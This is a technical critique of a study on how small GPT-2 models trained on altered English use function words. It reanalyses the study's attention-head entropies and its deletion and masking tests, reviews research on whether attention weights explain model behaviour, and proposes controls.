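Under natural English, Yang and colleagues found that a small number of heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, won on most of the sub-phenomena. The wins were more scattered in most of the altered conditions. They interpret the concentrated pattern as a sign of specialised representations of function words. These are the entropies for each training run:

| Training condition | Seed 42 | Seed 53 | Seed 67 | Mean (bits) | Effective number of heads at the mean |
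|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.47 | 2.05 | 3.71 | 2.74 | 6.7 |
| Five function words | 3.42 | 1.81 | 3.40 | 2.87 | 7.3 |
| Enlarged inventory | 3.57 | 3.78 | 3.26 | 3.53 | 11.6 |
| Set by the next word | 3.71 | 3.78 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 12.1 |
| Shuffled | 3.47 | 3.69 | 3.77 | 3.64 | 12.5 |
| Moved off phrase boundaries | 3.55 | 4.47 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 16.2 |

The mean entropies fit the description. Natural English has the lowest, equivalent to about 7 heads sharing the wins equally, and the version with displaced function words has the highest, equivalent to about 16. Even 16 is fairly concentrated, because choosing the winner of each sub-phenomenon at random from the 144 heads would give an entropy of about 5.4 bits, equivalent to about 42 heads.

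Individual runs do not always follow the pattern in the averages. The natural English model trained with seed 67 has an entropy of 3.71 bits, or about 13 effective heads, which makes it more diffuse than the average model in every altered condition except the one with displaced function words. The same training text produced another model with only about four effective heads. Yang and colleagues write in the revised text that natural English has a lower standard deviation than the shuffled version, but their table shows the reverse, with 0.861 for natural English and 0.156 for the shuffled version. They also suggest that seed 67 gives higher entropy in all conditions, but it gives the highest of the three values only for natural English and the shuffled version. It gives the lowest for the enlarged inventory and the version set by the next word.

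In the first version of the study, the figure in the main text makes the contrast look sharper than it is, because it shows only seed 53 and the other two seeds appear in an appendix. Of the three seeds, seed 53 happens to give the lowest entropy for natural English and the highest for displaced function words, a gap of 2.42 bits. With seed 67 the gap is only 0.32 bits. With seed 53, the model with five function words also has the lowest entropy in the table, 1.81 bits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lack of variety among function words weakens specialisation.

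With three runs per condition, chance could explain even the largest difference between means. Welch's t-test comparing natural English with displaced function words gives a p-value of about 0.11. The difference between natural English and the condition with five function words is much smaller than the variation within each condition.

The means in the table obscure a pattern in the individual runs. Three of the 18 runs have entropies below 2.5 bits, while the other 15 lie between 3.26 and 4.47. Two of the three low-entropy runs used natural English and the third used five function words, the two conditions that were meant to leave frequency, phrase type and phrase position intact. If the three low-entropy runs had fallen at random among the 18, all three would have landed in these two conditions only about 2.5% of the time. This is only suggestive, because the calculation groups the conditions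 after looking at the results. Still, it suggests a more modest hypothesis than the original one, that intact function words allow a few heads to dominate, but whether this happens depends on the training run.

The probe gives little support to the claim that models with equal scores work differently. In the revised results, two pairs of altered conditions have nearly equal scores, and the probe gives no clear evidence of different mechanisms in either pair. The shuffled version and the one set by the next word have mean entropies of 3.64 and 3.60 bits. The mean entropies for the enlarged inventory and displaced function words differ by about half a bit, but the individual runs overlap. Similar entropies do not rule out different mechanisms, since two models can spread their wins equally widely over heads that do quite different things.

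### Scores for heads that ignore function words

Function words are so common that a head can get a fairly high function attention score without distinguishing them from other words. If each word's partner were picked at random from the rest of the sentence, the head's score would, on average, equal the share of function words in the sentence. Not counting the full stop, that share is 2 out of 7, or 0.29, for "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him" and 5 out of 10, or 0.50, for "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden".

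A head that always attends to the previous word is a more realistic case. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that gave more than half their attention to the previous token on average. With such a head in GPT-2, "dog" attends to "a" and "is" attends to "dog", so under the probe "dog" has equally strong links to both its neighbours. If ties go to the preceding word, the head again scores 0.29 for the first sentence and 0.50 for the second, since nearly every function word has exactly one word after it.

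In a real model the links are never exactly equal, and small differences decide which neighbour becomes the partner. If the links to function words are always slightly stronger, every word next to a function word gets one as its partner, and the scores rise to 0.43 and 0.70. If they are always slightly weaker, the scores fall to 0.14 and 0.30. A previous-word head could score high or low on a sub-phenomenon because of tiny differences in weight, even though it does the same thing in every sentence.

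Attention to the first word can distort the score even more. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates stretches of text. They suspect that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply. Their probe ignored this marker. In a GPT-2 model, the first word of a sentence could serve the same purpose. A head that sends all its attention there would score at least 0.90 on the sentence about the dogs, only because that sentence begins with "a", and at most 0.14 on the sentence about Brian. Because BLiMP's sentences follow templates, a head like this might score highest on sets whose sentences usually begin with a determiner, but not on sets whose sentences begin with a name.

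| Invented head | "brian thought that ..." | "a dog is happily ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses partners at random | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Attends to previous word, ties go left | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Attends to previous word, slightly more to function words | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Attends to first word | at most 0.14 | at least 0.90 |

Base rates alone cannot explain why the entropy differs between conditions, because all the versions of English that Yang and colleagues probed contain the same number of function words. All but one of the versions also keep these words in the same positions, and across those versions a head that attended purely by position would score the same on a given sentence. Low entropy may mean that a model has heads specialised for function words, but it may also mean that one head attends to the previous or the first word more consistently than the others. Training on natural English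 might well encourage either kind of head.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Clark and colleagues show how much a simple positional control can change the interpretation. They compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using whichever distance worked best for that relation:

| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
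| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Verb and particle ("pick up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun and modifying noun ("stock market") | 70.4 | 70.2 |

The head for verb particles has the highest accuracy, but position alone could account for most of it. The head for modifying nouns does no better than the position-based rule. The heads for determiners and direct objects do far better than that rule, so they must respond to something besides distance.

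Researchers could easily make the same comparison for function heads. For each sub-phenomenon, they could report the winning score alongside the share of function words and the scores of rules that always choose the previous, next or first word. The best of 144 heads will usually beat the average score even if none of them has anything to do with function words, so the fair comparison is with the best of 144 heads in an untrained network. Clark and colleagues used a related baseline for a classifier they trained on BERT's attention, giving it the attention weights of a network that had BERT's learned word vectors but otherwise random weights.

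Another control would keep the attention weights fixed but randomly change which words count as function words, with the same number in each sentence. Researchers would then find the new winners and recalculate the entropy. If the winners were equally concentrated, the result would not be specific to function words. A simpler check uses content words. Every partner is either a function word or some other word, so the head with the lowest function attention score is also the one that most often links words to words that aren't function words. If those heads are just as concentrated under natural English, attention may simply be more regular in these models.

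Yang and colleagues report none of these controls. They repeat the probe on two more seeds, which shows how much results vary between training runs but cannot separate attention to function words from attention to positions. Others could run the controls, because individual models from the study are publicly available. One is *GPT2_more_function_67*, published by xiulinyang and trained with the enlarged inventory and seed 67. Anyone using the released models should first check that they reproduce the published entropies, because this model's description gives a learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) of 0.0001, while the first version of the study gives 0.0005.

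A function head that passed all these tests would still not explain how well a model does on grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used a different kind of probe, training classifiers to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of 32 language models. The classifiers' performance on a model did not clearly predict that model's accuracy on BLiMP, either overall or on individual phenomena.

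## Whether attention weights show what a model uses

A head that reliably attends to function words may still take little information from them. If the value vector at the attended position is close to zero, that position adds almost nothing to the head's output, even with an attention weight of 0.9.

### Weight and contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the weight and the vector together. The learned transformation that the model applies to a head's output is linear, so one can apply it to each value vector separately and call the result $f(x_j)$. The head then adds this to position $i$:

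$$y_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The contribution of position $j$ is the length, or norm, of its term in the sum, $a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose a head at "barked" in "the dog barked" divides its attention between the two earlier words (the numbers are invented):

| | Attention weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "dog" | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

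"The" gets more than twice as much attention as "dog", but "dog" contributes nearly twice as much to the result. The probe for function heads would still record "the" as the partner of "barked".

Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was on average 22% of their mean. Commas, full stops and BERT's special markers received large weights but had short vectors. For the marker that separates stretches of text, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69).

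The same seems to be true of common words. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Common words got about as much attention as rare ones, but their vectors were shorter. Without the markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 for vector length and 0.28 for attention weight.

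Function words are among the most frequent words in English, so attention weights in BERT probably overstate how much these words contribute. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, this also complicates comparisons between training conditions. The enlarged inventory makes each function word about a tenth as frequent, which might lengthen its vectors, and the same attention weight would then carry more information than in natural English. This is a conjecture. The correlations are also averages over all of BERT's heads, so a few heads, which would be the interesting ones, could still have long vectors for function words.

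Length is not enough either, because vectors can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore added a third factor, the direction of each vector relative to the output:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(y_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

These contributions add up to 1 but can be negative. In the example, if the vectors for "the" and "dog" are at right angles, "the" contributes 0.25 and "dog" 0.75. If they point in opposite directions, the contributions become −1.4 and 2.4, even though the weights and lengths are the same.

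In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Leaving out the first token of each text raised this to 45%, and also accounting for direction raised it to 83%. Cunningham and Cirone defined contribution using these same factors, so the percentages don't show that the measure captures anything important. Their removal test is better evidence that it does. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, they set the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero. This made predictions worse by a larger amount when they ranked tokens by contribution than by attention weight.

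Another difficulty is that after the first layer, the vector at each word's position already mixes in information from other words. The function heads that Yang and colleagues found under natural English were mostly in layers 3 and 4. By then, the vector at "rebecca" in "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him" may include information that an earlier head copied from "that". A later head could get this information by attending to "rebecca", and the probe would not detect it. Similarly, a head that attends to "that" may be retrieving information about "thought".

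### Tokens that attract attention but pass on little

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful. Many language models put most of this spare attention on a few tokens, called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the sinks in models that read from left to right are typically the first tokens of a text, strong delimiters and tokens with little meaning of their own. Some function words could belong to the last group.

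Sinks tend to have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the length of the first token's value vector relative to a typical one in the same head, and found a median ratio between 0.05 and 0.30 in five open models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a head attending mainly to short value vectors adds very little to the vector it updates, so the head has almost no effect on that word.

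Sinks still have some effect on the model's output. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector in Llama to zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that the other tokens' value vectors point in roughly similar directions, while the first token's points slightly away from them. They propose that the sink cancels the sum of many small, irrelevant contributions. It would then matter to the computation without conveying anything about the word at that position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports the idea that the word's identity matters little. In Llama 2 7B, normalization turned the extreme internal values behind sinks into almost the same vector for different tokens.

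A head that scores highly on the function-head probe by attending to the first word may therefore pass on no information about that word, even if the word is a determiner. Some large models also develop sinks at other positions in their middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that these sinks were absent or very weak in small base models, so they probably matter little for a small GPT-2.

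### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated a broader version of this problem in 2019. They had often presented attention weights as a heat map over a text and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer combining the results.

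Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and how much removing the word changes the output. The agreement was modest. For film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.44. For newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.67 for the reviews and between 0.75 and 0.79 for the posts. Attention weights apparently track the importance of words better when each position contains information only about its own word, which isn't true of the deeper layers of GPT-2.

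Next, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review the model attended strongly to "waste", but shifting the attention to words such as "was" left the prediction unchanged. They found such alternatives for a large share of texts. Medical notes that the model classed as showing diabetes were an exception, perhaps because a few words in them are decisive.

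Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so a trained model might never produce the alternatives. Besides, a second possible explanation does not make the original one false.

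Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that two trained models can have nearly the same score but very different attention weights. They trained complete models to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This was harder than changing the weights separately for each text, but it often worked. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of classification performance) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. The average difference between their attention weights was 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69.

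But the ordinary model's weights were more informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets to a simpler network that processes each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the weights of the model trained to differ. Ordinary training had evidently produced weights that reflect which words matter for the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed two checks that would be useful for any claim about attention. One is to train a model whose attention weights are always equal. On two news datasets, this lowered the score by less than one point, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The other is to train the same model with several seeds and measure how much attention varies between runs.

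Later work was less conclusive than either title. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words to see how quickly a model's decision flipped, and found that combining attention weights with their gradients ranked words better than the weights alone. The survey *Attention, please!* (2021) reports that Vashishth and colleagues, who examined a wider range of tasks, found that attention weights do correlate with measures of importance. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions the argument of Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone needs attention for this purpose when more direct measures exist. Attention weights often contain some information about importance, but they don't rank words reliably, and how far one can trust them depends on the model and the task. Wiegreffe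 and Pinter themselves warn against expecting one true, faithful account from attention weights.

### Different attention patterns that solve the same task

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their models to attend differently. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that ordinary training can also lead to very different attention patterns, using a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. The models learned to continue strings of brackets of several types, in which "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket is allowed, a model needs to identify the most recent bracket that is still open. The intuitive solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, which computer scientists call the top of the stack. Earlier researchers had observed such stack-like attention in trained models.

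The main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first-layer output depends only on a bracket's type and depth (how many brackets are open at that point). For such a model to predict optimally on strings of every length, the two brackets of each matched pair must cancel out in the second layer's sum. This "balance condition" is necessary provided every bracket has a usable value vector. It is also sufficient if the first layer produces suitable outputs and the feed-forward network is large enough.

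The proof that it is necessary starts from the fact that a completed pair does not affect which bracket may come next. Suppose such a pair left a small remainder in the sum. Inserting the same pair a thousand times would make the remainder a thousand times larger. After the model rescaled the sum to a fixed length, almost no information about the open bracket would be left, and the model would fail on the long string.

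Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, because it restricts the weighted vectors and not the weights alone. Even a head that attends equally to everything can solve the task. Take the string "([]{" and suppose that each opening bracket has a value vector $u$ for its type and depth, while the matching closing bracket has the same vector with a minus sign. With equal weights, the sum is proportional to

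$$u_{\text{round},1} + u_{\text{square},2} - u_{\text{square},2} + u_{\text{curly},2} = u_{\text{round},1} + u_{\text{curly},2}$$

The square brackets have disappeared, and only the unclosed brackets remain. The last token indicates that the current depth is 2, so the model's feed-forward network can read off the type at that depth and predict "}". A stack-like head would get the same answer by putting all its weight on "{". Both solutions use the last unclosed bracket as their cue, but their algorithms differ. In the first solution, the structure of the string is entirely in the value vectors, so anyone who saw only the equal weights might think the model does not use that structure.

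Wen and colleagues then trained small models with two layers and one head per layer, on strings with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not develop stack-like attention. For 40 random initializations, the researchers measured the average squared difference between the models' attention patterns on the same string. It was 2.20 with information about position and 2.27 without, nearly as large as the 2.85 between purely random patterns.

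The amount of variation depends on the architecture. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, even though the theorem allows many solutions in that case too. The theorem shows which patterns can work, but not how often training will produce them. The models were highly accurate on strings of familiar lengths but far from optimal on strings about 16 times as long as those in training, so they had not learned a fully general method. Adding a term that favored balance to the training objective improved their performance on the longer strings.

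Like attention weights, other components of a transformer can mislead when examined in isolation. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers with different behavior can share any given weight matrix. They call methods that examine one component at a time "myopic", but their results do not rule out explanations that consider the whole network.

### Information that can be decoded but is not needed

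In a more recent study of bracket strings, attention was a better guide to what a model uses than other internal signals were. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, also trained models with two layers and one head per layer. Their basic task had 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, and the harder versions had up to 40 types and 18 levels. Models trained on the basic task were 98.2% to 100% accurate on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart.

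They looked for three kinds of information: the current depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the top of the stack. Small trained probes could partly recover depth and distance from the model's vectors, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between predicted and true values. They read the top of the stack directly from the attention weights. At a closing bracket, the second layer gave at least about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket.

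Sharma and colleagues then interfered with each of these signals. For depth and distance, they removed the directions in the vectors that the probes used. For the top of the stack, they blocked attention from the closing bracket to the correct opening bracket:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Remove depth directions (harder tasks) | 0 |
| Remove two distance directions (basic task) | 0.0 |
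| Remove two random directions (basic task) | −19.7 |
| Block attention to the correct bracket (harder tasks) | −96.7 |
| Block attention to a random position (harder tasks) | −1.4 |

The vectors therefore encoded depth and distance, but the models did not need that information there. Removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones that encode distance. Blocking a single attention link, however, left the models unable to do the task.

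The contrast is somewhat less clean than the table suggests. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, the share of attention going to the correct bracket dropped by between 0.78 and 0.89. The model may use depth or distance to find the bracket but not afterwards, so "decodable but not used" describes only a particular place in the network. However, the intervention removed between 8 and 32 of 64 dimensions, so it should be compared with removing the same number of random directions.

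The correct bracket receives nearly all the attention, so blocking a random position would have little effect in any case. When the correct bracket is blocked, softmax redistributes its share among the other positions, so the head loses the right information and also takes in a large amount of irrelevant information. The link to the correct bracket is clearly necessary for these models, but this experiment cannot separate the two kinds of damage.

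Stack-like attention was rare in the models Wen and colleagues studied, but most models in this study showed it. The two studies used different numbers of bracket types, nesting depths and string lengths, and it is unclear which of these differences matters. One additional training run in this study reached similar accuracy by using attention in the first layer instead of the second.

Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in a small experiment on subject-verb agreement, where blocking attention revealed that models with nearly equal accuracy relied on different layers. They trained four models, differing only in their random seed, on template sentences with up to three distracting phrases between subject and verb. All four reached between 99.2% and 99.4% accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to about 50%, which is chance.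 The fourth also used the first layer and failed only when they blocked this attention in both layers.

### What attention patterns are still good for

Attention patterns can suggest what to test. In the sentence about Brian, a GPT-2 with 144 heads has 3,024 attention links among the six words up to "criticizing", if each word is one token. A head that attends mostly to "that" may help locate the start of the clause. A researcher could block the head's link to "that" and check whether the model's preference for "him" weakens, then block an equally strong link in another head for comparison.

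Small attention weights are also informative. A head that gives the token "that" almost no attention receives almost nothing from the token's position, unless the value vector there is unusually long. A small weight can therefore rule out a direct route through the head, although the same information may arrive by another path.

Choosing targets by large weights alone would miss a head that spreads its attention evenly, as in the bracket solution with equal weights, or one that attends weakly to a position with a long vector. Ranking links by the size of their contribution reduces the second risk. This ranking would also be useful in the function-head probe, which could then treat the word that contributes most to a given word as its partner. Testing whether the heads it finds matter for grammar would still require disabling them and measuring the change in accuracy.

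## Removing function words at test time

Yang and colleagues tested whether models use function words by taking the words away and checking whether the models' answers got worse. They did this in two ways, with every model except the ones trained without function words. Deletion removes the function words from the BLiMP sentences. Masking leaves them in place but blocks attention to and from them, so the other words can no longer use information from them. Neither method involves further training.

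### What deletion and masking leave in place

The sentence about Brian changes as follows, if each word is one token and a box stands for a masked word:

| | Sentence | Position of "rebecca" | Position of "criticizing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him . | 4 | 6 |
| Deletion | brian thought rebecca criticizing him . | 3 | 4 |
| Masking | brian thought □ rebecca □ criticizing him . | 4 | 6 |

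Deletion removes the identity of the function words, any sign that they were there, and the original spacing of the content words. Masking should remove only the identity of the function words. GPT-2 adds a vector for the position number to each token, so the masked sentence still has gaps at positions 3 and 5. A model could in principle treat a gap as a sign that a function word was there.

However, masking does not quite turn function words into the "content-free placeholders" that Yang and colleagues describe. GPT-2 predicts each word from the position just before it. In the example, it predicts "him" or "himself" from "criticizing", which can still attend to "brian" and "rebecca". But if the sentence ended in "talking about him" or "talking about himself", the model would predict the pronoun from "about". Masking cuts this position off from the rest of the sentence, so the prediction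 would depend only on the word "about" and its position number, and not on the two names, which masking should have left available. Deletion avoids both problems in this sentence, because the model would then predict the pronoun from "talking", which can attend to both names.

### What happened to the scores

In the revised version of the study, deletion lowered accuracy more than masking did. The models trained on natural English lost the most accuracy under deletion, followed by those with five function words and those with displaced function words. The models whose function words were shuffled or set by the next word lost the least. Yang and colleagues interpret a larger drop as stronger reliance on function words.

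The masking results are harder to interpret. The enlarged inventory has the largest average drop, but that drop is not statistically significant, and the effect of masking varies considerably between training runs. With only three runs, a single bad one can make the average large without making it significant. For example, if the three runs of one condition lost 1, 2 and 15 points and those of another lost 4, 4.5 and 5, the first would have the larger average drop (6 points against 4.5), but a t-test on each condition would give p = 0.31 for the first and p = 0.004 for the second. The evidence that masking does any harm would be much stronger in the second condition.

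The first version of the study reported a different pattern. Under both methods, the drops were largest for models trained on natural English, five function words or displaced function words, and small for those trained on the enlarged inventory or the shuffled version. Masking also harmed the models with displaced function words more than those trained on natural English. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models with displaced function words relied more on the identity of function words than on their position, and used this as part of their evidence for distinct internal mechanisms. Their summary attributed the finding partly to "function-head ablation", but the experiment removed words and did not disable any attention heads.

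The larger drop may also result from how masking works. In "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden", the model predicts "chasing" from the position of "happily". In the displaced version, "a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden", it predicts "chasing" from "is", a position that masking cuts off from the other words. Moving function words next to the words they depend on puts them directly before more nouns and verbs, which often determine the result on a BLiMP pair. Masking may therefore block more information about content words in this condition, even if models trained in it rely on function words no more than other models do. Counting how many of the words that determine the result directly follow a function word in each condition would show how much this matters.

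### A model that starts higher has further to fall

The enlarged inventory had a small drop in accuracy in the first version but the largest average drop under masking in the revision. Before function words were removed, its models scored only 8.5 points above chance in the first version, compared with 17.3 for the natural English models. In the revision they scored 19.7 points above chance. The drop in the first version may have been small only because these models had learned little that removing function words could damage.

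One remedy is to express the drop as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. If $A$ is the accuracy before the removal and $A'$ the accuracy after it, both in percent, this share is

$$r = \frac{A - A'}{A - 50}$$

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. In this table the scores before deletion are real and the scores after it are invented:

| Training condition | Before (%) | After (%) | Drop (points) | Share of advantage lost |
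|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 72.7 | 61.0 | 11.7 | 52% |
| Shuffled | 67.0 | 57.0 | 10.0 | 59% |

The natural English models lose more points, but the shuffled ones lose a larger share of their original score. Neither measure is correct in general. The point loss measures how many more answers go wrong, and the share measures how much of the model's original success is lost. A claim about reliance is safer if both measures support it.

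The share of the advantage lost can mislead when accuracy is near chance. A model that falls from 52% to 51% has lost half its advantage over chance, but a one-point difference may be noise. On individual sub-phenomena, accuracy can also start below 50%, because a model may consistently prefer the ungrammatical sentence. Suppose removing function words lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on one set and raises it from 30% to 50% on another. The average stays at 60%, so the model appears to ignore function words, even though removing them changed its answers on both sets.

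Accuracy also does not measure changes that leave the answer the same. A model may give the sentence with "him" a log-probability 5 units higher than the alternative before deletion and 1 unit higher afterwards. Its answer is still correct, so accuracy does not change. In another model, this gap may shift from 0.5 to −0.1, a much smaller change that makes the answer wrong. Reporting the change in the gap alongside the change in accuracy would distinguish these cases.

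### Removing other words instead

Removing any two words from a seven-word sentence is likely to cause some errors. A drop in accuracy after removing function words therefore shows that these words are special only if it differs from the drop after removing other words.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, included such a comparison. They studied an LSTM and removed words from the preceding text while it predicted the next word. In one experiment on newspaper articles, they left the five most recent tokens alone and removed either all content words or all function words from the rest of a 300-token stretch. For each case they also removed the same number of words at random. They measured the effect as an increase in perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse:

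| Words removed | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| All content words | about 65% |
| The same number of words at random | about 17% |
| All function words | about 15% |

Removing function words had much the same effect as removing as many words at random, so the 15% increase gives little reason to think that the model depended on function words in particular. Removing content words did far more damage than removing the same number of words at random. When Khandelwal and colleagues left the 20 most recent tokens intact, only removing content words still had a sizeable effect.

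These results do not show how a GPT-2 model would behave on BLiMP. Perplexity reflects the topic of a text as well as its grammar, and the topic depends mostly on content words. The experiment also defined function words more broadly, as everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it included pronouns. The same design could still be applied to BLiMP, and Yang and colleagues report no comparable control.

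This control needs some care with minimal pairs. The sentence about Brian contains two function words, so the control would remove two content words. If one of them is "rebecca", the sentence loses the word that makes "himself" ungrammatical, and an error would be unsurprising. A fair control should keep the content words that decide the answer and remove others at random, just as Yang and colleagues left out the sub-phenomena in which a function word decides the answer.

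The relevant comparison is then how much more accuracy each group of models loses without function words than without content words. Suppose the natural English models lose 12 points without function words and 9 without content words, while the shuffled models lose 8 and 5. Removing function words hurts the natural English models more, but in both groups the drop is 3 points larger than in the content-word control, so the natural English models would just be more sensitive to missing words of any kind.

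### Lost information and unfamiliar sentences

A model may fail on a shortened sentence because it lacks information or because it has never seen sentences of that kind. For example, deleting the function words from "the sisters of cheryl bake" and "the sisters of cheryl bakes" leaves "sisters cheryl bake" and "sisters cheryl bakes". Without "of", nothing in the string shows that Cheryl is not the subject, so even a perfect learner could go wrong. Deleting "the" from "the dog barks" and "the dog bark" leaves "dog barks" and "dog bark", where the verb still has to match a singular noun. A model trained on natural English might fail here because it has seldom seen a singular noun like "dog" without a determiner. Accuracy would fall in both cases, but only the first deletion removes information that the model needs.

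Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They did not train their model on altered text because they wanted to know what an ordinarily trained model uses. They noted that the losses they measured were therefore upper bounds, and would probably have been smaller if the model had learned to handle such text.

The central study has a reference point that helps separate the two causes. All its versions of English keep the content words in the same order, so deleting the function words turns every condition's test sentences into the same strings. These strings are also the normal test for the models trained without function words, which scored 60.7%. Because those models were trained on such sentences, their score indicates roughly how well a model of this size can do with content words alone.

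Suppose deletion took the natural English models down to 57.7%, a number invented for illustration. The drop of 15 points would then divide into two parts:

$$72.7 - 57.7 = (72.7 - 60.7) + (60.7 - 57.7) = 12.0 + 3.0$$

The first part, 12 points, is the gap between a model that has function words and one that has learned to work without them. The remaining 3 points would arise because the natural English models had not learned to work without them.

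The same reference point shows how little the order of the drops reveals. The next table assumes that deletion brings the models in every condition down to exactly 60.7%, so that all of them do equally well without function words:

| Training condition | Accuracy before deletion (%) | Drop if all fall to 60.7% | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 72.7 | 12.0 | 53% |
| Five function words | 70.9 | 10.2 | 49% |
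| Enlarged inventory | 69.7 | 9.0 | 46% |
| Moved off phrase boundaries | 69.7 | 9.0 | 46% |
| Set by the next word | 67.4 | 6.7 | 39% |
| Shuffled | 67.0 | 6.3 | 37% |

Natural English has the largest drop and the two conditions that break the link to phrase types have the smallest, as in the actual results. The order is the same whether the drops are measured as shares or in points. Any other common level would give the same order of drops in points, because subtracting the same number from every original score keeps their ranking.

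These drops would still show reliance in one sense, since the natural English models would gain 12 points from having function words in the test sentences and the shuffled models only 6.3. But this would repeat what the original scores had already shown. The order of the deletion drops is therefore weak evidence that the models differ in how they use function words, beyond differing in how well they do with them.

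The accuracy after deletion would be more informative than the drop, because it compares all the models on identical sentences. If the natural English models did worse than the shuffled ones, they would be less able to manage without function words. If they did better, and especially if they scored above 60.7%, training with function words would have taught them something about grammar that they could apply even when those words were missing. That result would support the idea that function words help a learner discover structure.

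### Training models on the reduced text

In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) designed their method to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. They trained a new GPT-2 model from scratch for each alteration, rather than altering the input to an existing model. Each model was trained on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, with the altered text as part of its input throughout.

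Each model predicted up to 512 tokens that followed another 512 tokens of earlier text. Only the earlier text was altered. To measure how much useful information an alteration removed, O'Connor and Andreas compared three kinds of model:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L$ is a model's average prediction error on new text. The three models had learned to predict from the altered earlier text, the full earlier text, and no earlier text, respectively. A value of 0 means the alteration removed nothing useful, and a value of 1 means the altered text is no better than no earlier text.

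Shuffling all the words of the earlier text removed 41% of the useful information for the first 256 predicted tokens and 84% for the next 256. Deleting everything except nouns removed less than 15% in either range. O'Connor and Andreas report that deleting function words also had very little effect. Some alterations caused large losses when researchers applied them only at test time, but removed almost no useful information once the models had trained with them. Much of the damage in such tests can therefore come from unfamiliar input.

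The finding about function words does not carry over to BLiMP, because the altered text was usually far from the word to be predicted, and the words just before that word were intact. O'Connor and Andreas say that their experiments do not cover grammar within a sentence. A determiner 300 words back can be useless for predicting the next word even if the determiner just before a noun is essential.

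Retraining also changes the question to how much function words help a model that can adapt to their absence, perhaps by finding a substitute. Suppose a model trained on natural English uses "was" to recognize that a verb follows, while a model trained without function words learns to recognize verbs by the ending "-ing". The second model may do just as well, but the first still relied on "was". Retraining can therefore understate how much the original model relied on function words. Removing them at test time can overstate that reliance, or understate it if other parts of the model compensate for the missing information.

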